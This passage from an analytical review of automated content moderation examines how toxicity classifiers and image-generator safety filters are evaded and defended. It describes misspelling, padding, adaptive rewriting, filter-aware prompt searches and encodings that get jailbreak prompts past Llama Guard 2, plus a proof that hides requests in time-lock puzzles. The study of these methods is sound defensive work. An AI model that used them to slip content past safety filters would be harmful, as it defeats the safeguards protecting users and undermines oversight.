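In a similar defence, Kurita and colleagues trained a model to predict the original word from a disguised version, using the characters in the disguised word and the words around it. A toxicity classifier then uses the model's internal representations together with ordinary word embeddings. The developer has to know roughly what kinds of alteration to expect, but not which words an attacker will disguise.

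To test it, the team wrote an attack that needed neither scores nor queries. They used a public collection of labelled comments to find 50,000 words associated with toxicity. A program then disguised those words in the test comments by scrambling letters, inserting look-alikes or substituting similar words. It also repeated harmless parts of each comment at its end. Ten people rated the toxicity of 200 comments in original and altered form, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Only half of those comments were originally toxic, so the check could have missed a modest loss of meaning.

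The table shows the share of toxic Wikipedia comments that each classifier caught.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Attacked | Attacked, after training on similar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.4% | 60.4% | 76.5% |
| Character-based model | 89.4% | 59.7% | 73.3% |
| Average of both | not reported | 72.5% | 79.9% |

Against the full attack, the character-based model was no better than BERT at catching toxic comments. It did slightly better than BERT when the program only changed spellings (64.2 per cent against 60.8), but worse when the program only repeated harmless words (81.0 against 88.2). Averaging the two models' scores caught more toxic comments, apparently because the combined system flagged more comments overall, harmless as well as toxic. Judging by the published F1 scores, about half of its flags were correct before the extra training, compared with about 59 per cent for each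 model alone.

Training on altered text also lowered BERT's share of correct flags on unaltered comments, from about 55 to 51 per cent, again calculated from F1. The attack program stayed the same throughout, so the study does not show what would happen if an attacker looked for weaknesses in the new model.

Jigsaw went further and removed the fixed vocabulary altogether. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a model that reads text as bytes, the numbers in which a computer stores characters. At each position it considers blocks of one to four bytes and computes

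representation at position i = Σ p(b, i) × x(b, i)

where x(b, i) is the embedding of the block of length b and p(b, i) is its weight. The four weights add up to 1, and the model learns how to set them. It can therefore learn which groups of letters are useful, and a misspelt word never becomes a single "unknown" unit.

Lees and colleagues tested the new Perspective model on English comments in which a program had altered up to 50 per cent of the letters, for example by changing "a" to "4" or "@" or by deleting a vowel. On unaltered text, the new model did about as well as the old Perspective and two other models. All four got worse as more letters were altered, but the new model did best at every level of alteration. After further training on text with 30 per cent of its letters altered, its AUC returned to 86.0 per cent, the same as on unaltered text. A competing model recovered to 84.5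 per cent, 2.1 points below its original result.

This is good evidence that reading bytes helps with misspellings, but the program chose its substitutions at random rather than in response to the model's scores. Nobody checked how readable the altered text was. AUC doesn't show how many acceptable comments a site would flag at its chosen threshold. A separate test of bias found that the model often rated harmless sentences containing Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" as highly as toxic sentences without those words.

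The English results also did not apply to the model that English-language sites were using at the time. Jigsaw launched the design in ten new languages on 9 December 2021, left the existing ones unchanged, and planned to move them later. It deployed a larger version than the one in the misspelling test. Reading bytes makes the input longer, and the team trained the model on sequences of at most 512 bytes. This may explain why Perspective later scored only the first 501 characters of a comment.

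### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the parts of a classifier that an attack exploits. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads, arranged in 12 layers of 12. A head collects information from the other words in a text to update the model's representation of each word. For word i, it computes

output(i) = Σ a(i, j) × v(j)

where v(j) is the information taken from word j and a(i, j) is the weight it receives. The weights for each word add up to 1. In "you are an idiot", a head might give most of the weight to "idiot" when updating "you", and thereby connect the insult to its target. Setting the head's output to zero removes its contribution and leaves the others running.

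The researchers trained both models on comments published by Jigsaw and, separately, on ToxiGen. A white-box attack then replaced words until a classifier changed its decision. Replacing "observations" with "terms" made one insult pass, and changing "USA" to "us" made a harmless complaint about immigration look toxic. Accuracy on the successful attacks was close to zero by design. The researchers switched off one head at a time and measured how many of these decisions became correct.

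The largest gain, 70.4 percentage points, came from switching off a single head in the RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw's comments. Ordinary accuracy reportedly fell by at most 0.6 points, but in that test two heads were off and only 7.9 per cent of comments were toxic, so missing more abuse hardly lowered accuracy. When half of the comments were toxic, switching off the single head lowered RoBERTa's ordinary accuracy by 11.6 points.

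An appendix makes it possible to separate the effects on toxic and acceptable text. It gives the gain from switching off two heads as the toxic share varies from 10 to 90 per cent. If T is the gain on toxic texts, N the gain on acceptable ones and r the toxic share, then

overall gain = r × T + (1 − r) × N

For RoBERTa on Jigsaw's comments, the gain was 87.06 points when 10 per cent of the comments were toxic and 9.90 points when 90 per cent were. Solving the two equations gives T ≈ 0.3 and N ≈ 96.7. With these values, the predicted gain for an even mixture is 48.5 points, close to the measured gain of 48.6. The next table shows the same calculation for all four classifiers, in percentage points.

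| Classifier and data | Attacked toxic texts | Attacked acceptable texts | Unaltered toxic texts | Unaltered acceptable texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0 | +74 | −21 | +1 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0 | +97 | −41 | +3 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | +13 | +34 | −2 | +1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +40 | +26 | +1 | −3 |

On Jigsaw's comments, the repair cleared acceptable texts that the attack had caused the classifier to flag. But it caught almost no additional disguised abuse and made both classifiers miss much more ordinary abuse. The heads seem to have been important for detecting toxicity, as the researchers concluded. On ToxiGen, the repair helped against evasion, especially for RoBERTa, which caught 40 percentage points more of the disguised hate but wrongly flagged about 3 points more of the harmless text.

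On ToxiGen, data augmentation worked better than switching off attention heads. Retraining on three unaltered texts for every attacked one raised accuracy on attacked texts to 45.3 per cent for BERT and 58.9 per cent for RoBERTa, compared with about 29 and 30 per cent with two heads switched off. It also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered texts. On Jigsaw comments, however, augmentation lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa.

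Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure how switching off a head in Llama Guard 2 affected the model's ordinary accuracy, and they did not run a new attack on any repaired classifier. The chosen heads worked almost equally well on held-out attacked texts, but those texts came from the original attack. An attacker with the weights could switch off the same heads and compute new gradients.

### Withholding scores, limiting attempts and reviewing comments

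Hiding scores from users adds no false positives, because it doesn't change how a site classifies comments. But it would not have hindered Kurita and colleagues' attack, which used no scores. It also makes it harder for honest users to understand why a site rejected their comments.

Query limits should slow attackers who need many attempts. Jigsaw set quotas for Perspective and considered requests for larger ones until February 2026. A quota would not have interrupted the search by Gil and colleagues, which ran entirely on their own classifier. None of the studies here measured how well a limit works against attackers who know about it and can spread their attempts over several accounts.

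Blocking users after repeated flags can wrongly block regular commenters even when the classifier's error rate is small. Suppose a site blocks anyone whose comments the classifier flags three times, and a user posts 50 acceptable comments. If the false positive rate is 2 per cent and the errors are independent, the chance of at least three flags is about 8 per cent. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, it is 89 per cent. Real errors are not independent. For example, someone who often writes about being gay or Muslim may trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

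Human reviewers can correct false positives and recognise disguises that the classifier misses, but only in comments they read. On the hypothetical site with 1,000 comments a day, 70 violating comments pass once half of the writers the classifier used to catch disguise their wording. Reviewers who read only flagged comments will miss all 70. If they also read 100 comments chosen at random from the 952 that passed, they will find about seven. Those seven can show the site which disguises are spreading, though reviewers have to read many acceptable comments to find them.

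### Detection inside image generators

Moderation can also happen while an image generator is producing a picture. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, using the prompt and the unfinished picture to predict which part to remove. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small classifier on this predicted noise at step 5 of 50. If the classifier detects that an unsafe image is forming, it stops the process. Prompts with very different wording can lead to similar pictures, so disguising the prompt should help an attacker less.

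The classifier was trained on 1,400 unsafe prompts and 1,400 ordinary photo captions, none written to evade a filter. Its accuracy was 91.0 per cent on a mixture of ordinary unsafe prompts and captions, and 93.8 per cent on adversarial prompts. The second figure is an average over six sets, one of unaltered sexual prompts and five from attacks built against other systems. No attacker tried to change the predicted noise itself, so the test shows only that attacks built against other systems mostly failed against this new kind of detector.

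The false positive rate is uncertain. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of unsafe prompts, the detector wrongly flagged an average of 7.2 per cent of captions in the adversarial test, but 26.1 per cent in the test of ordinary prompts. Even when the unsafe examples were unaltered sexual prompts, the rate was 26 per cent in one sample and 6 per cent in another. The harmless examples were all photo captions, while the unsafe prompts came from users of image generators. The detector may therefore owe some of its success to recognising the style of prompts for AI art, and it might flag harmless prompts in that style more often.

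In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested their defence against an informed attacker. The defence examines the attention heads in the part of the generator that reads the prompt. For each head, the team found the direction that best separated unsafe prompts from ordinary ones. The filter measures how far a new prompt lies in each direction, averages the results and rejects the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

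SneakyPrompt, an attack with only black-box access, produced explicit images for 46 of 100 target prompts without the AEIOU filter and for none with it, according to human judges. The team then tested MMA, an attack that was given knowledge of the filter and a copy of the model that reads prompts. MMA searched for a prompt that kept the target's meaning while staying below the filter's threshold. It succeeded for 75 of 100 targets without the filter and 28 with it. Testing only SneakyPrompt would have suggested that AEIOU prevented every attack.

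The team added 25 of the successful prompts to the training data and gave them extra weight, after which MMA succeeded for only 6 targets. Combining AEIOU with ESD, one of the unlearning methods, reduced this to zero, but the attack had been adapted only to AEIOU, and an attacker who adapted it to both might do better.

AEIOU wrongly flagged 0.85 per cent of harmless prompts. But the harmless set excluded every caption with a sensitive word, so this figure is weak evidence of how often AEIOU would wrongly flag requests for medical illustrations or classical nudes.

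## Why the classifiers stayed easy to evade

In 2017 a doubled letter was enough to get an insult past Perspective. In 2026 a program needed up to twelve rounds of rewriting, but it still got almost half of its abusive posts past GPT-5.5 in readable form. Five plausible explanations each account for some of the results but not others: classifiers learn surface cues instead of meaning, readers can understand garbled text, evaders can try again, language changes faster than training data, and providers gain little from fixing the problem.

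### Surface cues and readers' repairs

Reliance on surface cues explains the older classifiers' errors well. Perspective flagged "not an idiot" and passed "idiiot", and in the 2024 audit group names raised scores while words such as "lucky" lowered them. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels, and a word like "idiot" predicts them well on ordinary text. A developer who tests only on ordinary text will therefore see few of these errors.

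Reliance on cues does not seem to be the whole problem. LLM moderators can interpret sentences and cope far better with spelling and irony, yet they missed 38.4 per cent of the posts in EvoHarmBench before any rewriting. Jian and colleagues conclude that current models do not reliably recognise indirectly expressed meaning that people can still understand. This claim is broader than the one that fits Perspective and harder to test, because almost any missed post could count as a failure of understanding.

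Evasion works because readers can still understand a message after changes that remove the cues a classifier relies on. They recognize "idiiot" at once, and most participants in the USENIX study picked out harmful words hidden in friendly reviews.

But models can now repair text too, and many LLMs can read sentences in which nearly every word has its letters shuffled. People, meanwhile, fail when a disguise depends on knowledge they lack, as the comedian who spoke of "the Island Man" found. People's remaining advantage seems to come more from seeing how a page looks and knowing what a community knows than from reading altered spellings. A failure to repair text also doesn't explain why Perspective passed three-quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, because those statements contained nothing to repair.

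### Second attempts and new words

In EvoHarmBench, rewriting posts in response to the moderation models' decisions more than doubled the average miss rate, which is good evidence that feedback helps attackers. Attacks can still work without feedback from the target, since Kurita and colleagues' attack sent no queries and Gil and colleagues ran their search on their own classifier. The models in EvoHarmBench also missed some posts before any rewriting, and feedback from those models can't explain these misses, although the people who wrote the posts may have learned from earlier blocks on the platforms.

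Changing language is a reasonable explanation for why code words evade classifiers. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language gave Jigsaw good reason to retrain Perspective. Readers in the 2024 audit also traced some misses to unfamiliar names for the target group.

However, some of the most effective methods are old. Lowd and Meek described padding with harmless words in 2005, and in 2026 it still got most harmful texts past Perspective. The stereotypes in ToxiGen are also old, so fresher data would not have fixed either problem on its own. Fine-tuning on real platform posts also made little difference in EvoHarmBench, where the wording changed each round, too quickly for any retraining schedule to keep up.

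### What providers gain from better filters

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found that toxic posts tend to keep people on a site. Jigsaw's definition assumes that toxic comments generally drive people away, which would give platforms a commercial reason to remove them. In the study, 742 recruits installed a browser extension that hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them for six weeks. The extension identified toxic text using Detoxify with a low threshold of 0.3.

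Hiding toxic posts reduced the advertisements people saw by 27 per cent on Facebook and 6 per cent on Twitter. Time on Facebook fell by 9 per cent, while time on related websites without the filter rose by 22 per cent, so a platform that filters more strictly may lose some of its audience to competitors. But people don't necessarily enjoy what holds their attention. In a separate survey experiment, toxic posts made participants 18 per cent more likely to open the comments, but there was some evidence that they wanted more money to read hateful posts again.

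Kalra (2025) offers weaker support. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, replacing recommendations with random posts cut exposure to toxic content by 27 per cent and usage by 35 per cent. But this also removed harmless posts that users would have liked, so much of the drop in usage may have nothing to do with toxicity.

However, an abstract by the economist Rafael Jiménez Durán, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), reports that moderation marginally increases advertising revenue. In his experiment, people attacked in hateful posts became more active after someone reported the posts. This and the earlier evidence could both be right, because protecting the target of an attack is different from hiding toxic text from everyone.

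Commercial incentives also cannot explain why academic classifiers fail, since their developers would gain from publishing a robust one. Hartmann and colleagues cite tests under realistic conditions in which Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still outperformed academic models. Weak incentives may have slowed repairs, but the classifiers would have been hard to repair anyway.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

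A provider could flag more posts to stop evasion, but most posts are acceptable, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Suppose a site receives a million posts, of which 1 per cent, or 10,000, break its rules. The table applies the error rates that Hartmann and colleagues measured for two services on two collections of text.

| Service and source of the rates | Violating posts caught (of 10,000) | False alarms (of 990,000) | Share of flags that are correct |
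|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, ToxiGen | 2,460 | 11,880 | 17% |
| Google, ToxiGen | 6,450 | 387,090 | 1.6% |
| Perspective, Civil Comments | 7,910 | 32,670 | 19% |
| Google, Civil Comments | 9,820 | 578,160 | 1.7% |

Perspective has a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent and a false negative rate of 75.4 per cent. Google's service has a false positive rate of 39.1 per cent and a false negative rate of 35.5 per cent. On these figures, choosing Google's service over Perspective would catch 3,990 more violating posts but flag 375,210 more acceptable ones, or about 94 for each additional violating post caught. If a reviewer took 30 seconds over each flagged post, reviewing Perspective's flags would take about 120 hours and reviewing Google's about 3,280.

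These totals assume that the benchmark rates carry over to the site. The even split between hateful and non-hateful texts in each benchmark doesn't distort the two error rates, because each rate is calculated within one class. The choice of texts within each class matters more. ToxiGen's harmless statements are about minority groups, whose names often trigger these services, whereas many ordinary posts mention no group. The totals are illustrations rather than forecasts, since Perspective catches more than three times as much with the Civil Comments rates.

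The share of violating posts matters just as much. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 per cent, and of violent and graphic content at 0.20 to 0.21 per cent. These figures describe what remains after enforcement, so the share among new posts must be higher. But if 0.1 per cent of the million posts broke a rule, Perspective, at its ToxiGen rates, would catch 246 of them and wrongly flag 11,988 others, so only 2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

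A high score can mislead for the same reason. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on data that was half toxic, according to the 2026 review. Suppose a score of 0.8 meant odds of 4 to 1 that a comment in that data was toxic. On a site where 1 per cent of comments are toxic, the odds become

4 × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.04

The chance that the comment is toxic is then about 4 per cent. (This is a best case, since Perspective's scores are not true probabilities.)

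The hypothetical site with 1,000 comments a day shows the effect of moving a model's threshold better than the table does, because the table compares two different models. When a tenth of the site's comments broke the rules, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 produced fewer than four false alarms for each extra rule-breaking comment caught. If only 1 per cent broke the rules, the same change would produce about 40.

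Evaders can also write comments that score below the new threshold. In 2017 the comment with "idiiot" scored lower than most random or misspelt words, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also have flagged typing errors and unfamiliar surnames.

In January 2025, Meta restricted its automatic filters mainly to serious violations and required more confidence before a removal. In the announcement, quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, Mark Zuckerberg called this "a trade-off" and accepted that Meta would catch less harmful content. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and says that it then halved its mistakes in the United States. The prevalence of most kinds of violating content barely changed, but that of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07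 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Meta attributed the rise partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

A better model can reduce both kinds of error, which a new threshold cannot. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that newer systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Meta also credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, which was 0.10–0.11 per cent in late 2025. By mid-2026, about 91 per cent of Meta's enforcement actions on Facebook were correct. To match that rate on the imaginary site while catching the same 2,460 posts, Perspective would have to raise only 243 false alarms instead of 11,880.

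### Formal limits on filtering

Some researchers have proved that certain kinds of filtering around language models are impossible. Whether these proofs apply to a public post depends on what its readers can do.

One of the two results in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore cannot recognise every harmful program that a model might write. This result doesn't cover insults, because they aren't programs, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

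The other result concerns codes. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, that the recipient may know how to reverse it, and that a forbidden message remains forbidden in code. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a filter permits some messages and forbids others.
2. Take one permitted message, such as "nice weather today", and one forbidden message, such as a threat.
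3. Some code turns the threat into "nice weather today", and the recipient may know it.
4. The filter must therefore forbid "nice weather today" as well.

The same argument applies to every permitted message, so the filter has to forbid everything or permit everything.

Readers of a public comment normally don't share a secret code with its writer. They can undo familiar spelling changes, such as a doubled letter or a look-alike character, but those changes can't turn a remark about the weather into a threat. The proof fails without the assumption that any code is possible, and a filter could in principle undo the same changes that readers do. The theorem is more relevant to a closed group that has agreed on a code. Such a group could organise harassment in public without outsiders noticing, though its coded insults wouldn't hurt a target who can't read them.

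The main proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) relies on the filter having less computing power than the model it protects. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a chosen, much longer time to solve. The attacker writes a prompt with a language model, but replaces the random numbers the model normally uses to choose its words with a puzzle that looks random and contains a harmful request. The resulting prompt looks innocent. The target model recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the target model has no time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

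The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist and that there are many possible innocent prompts. It proves only that some models cannot be protected by a fast filter, and the proof uses a specially constructed model whose behaviour, according to the paper, may be contrived. The later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds a practical test with 1,097 prompts written to get around safety measures. Llama Guard 2 let through 34 per cent of them as written and between 66 and 88 per cent after simple encodings. The encodings help an attacker only because the model behind the filter can decode the text.

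The puzzle has no counterpart in a public post, because people scrolling through comments won't spend hours on a calculation to find out whether someone has insulted them. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filtering a model's output, but only for harm that is hard to judge, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They concede that filtering output is trivial when harm is easy to determine. Abuse that any reader recognises may still be hard for a program to detect, but neither paper proves that it must be.

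Ball and colleagues note that companies keep their filters small because large ones add delay and cost. A platform that checks every post has the same reasons to use a small model, even if a larger one would detect more disguised posts.

### What an evadable filter can still do

A filter that determined people can evade may still stop those who make no effort to evade it, and plenty of threats are undisguised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after Meta relaxed its enforcement. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, including open calls for murder.

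Those counts exaggerate the change, because the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 to 5.6 million.

| Kind of comment | Before, per 10,000 | After, per 10,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 8 | 14 | +66% |
| Targeted hate | 31 | 54 | +71% |
| Bullying and harassment | 71 | 71 | none |

Meta had also begun recommending more political content, which may have attracted angrier commenters. The group labelled the comments with language models that were about 79 per cent accurate, so rare categories could contain many errors. Meta disputes the findings and says the prevalence of hate speech remained stable throughout 2025. The study shows that many people post open threats, but it is weak evidence that the relaxed filters caused the increase.

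Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, isolated the effect of a filter more convincingly. Cheng worked at Meta, and the team had data on 412 million Facebook comments by adults in the United States. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement hid comments above one threshold, and above a higher one it deleted them and warned the writer. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so differences in what happens next probably come from the intervention. Other systems and user reports also affected which comments disappeared, so the team calculated

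effect = (outcome just above − outcome just below) / (deletion rate just above − deletion rate just below)

In the week after first deleting a user's comment, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of that user's comments, compared with an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. The reduction was still present after four weeks, when users were no longer posting significantly less. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion also reduced later interventions by about 0.9 from an average of 1.5, partly because people posted fewer comments of any kind. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads, and hiding comments had no significant effect anywhere.

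This study measured rule-breaking by counting the comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so it couldn't distinguish users who learned to disguise threats from those who stopped making them. Disguise is less likely to explain the results for other people in the short threads. Facebook also intervened against them less often, even though it hadn't told them about the deletion and they therefore had no reason to start disguising their comments.

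In Jiménez Durán's Twitter experiment, by contrast, reporting hateful posts did not change how active the posters were or how likely they were to post hate again. A report doesn't guarantee a removal or a warning, which may explain why the result differed from Facebook's. Having to disguise a post could also deter people, since it takes time and may lose readers, but neither experiment measured how many people gave up for that reason.

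The best evidence on exposure comes from the browser extension, which hid 7 per cent of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared and lowered the average toxicity score of what people saw by 73 per cent. Users' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious. If so, catching some abuse may prevent more.

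The 73 per cent figure is probably too high as a measure of all abuse, because Detoxify both selected the posts to hide and scored the results. Any insult it failed to recognise counted as harmless both before and after posts were hidden. The people whose posts were hidden also didn't know about the extension, so they had no reason to evade it. A platform's own filter would lose some of this benefit as users adapted. The hypothetical site's filter, for example, would still catch 30 of 100 violating comments after the disguises spread.
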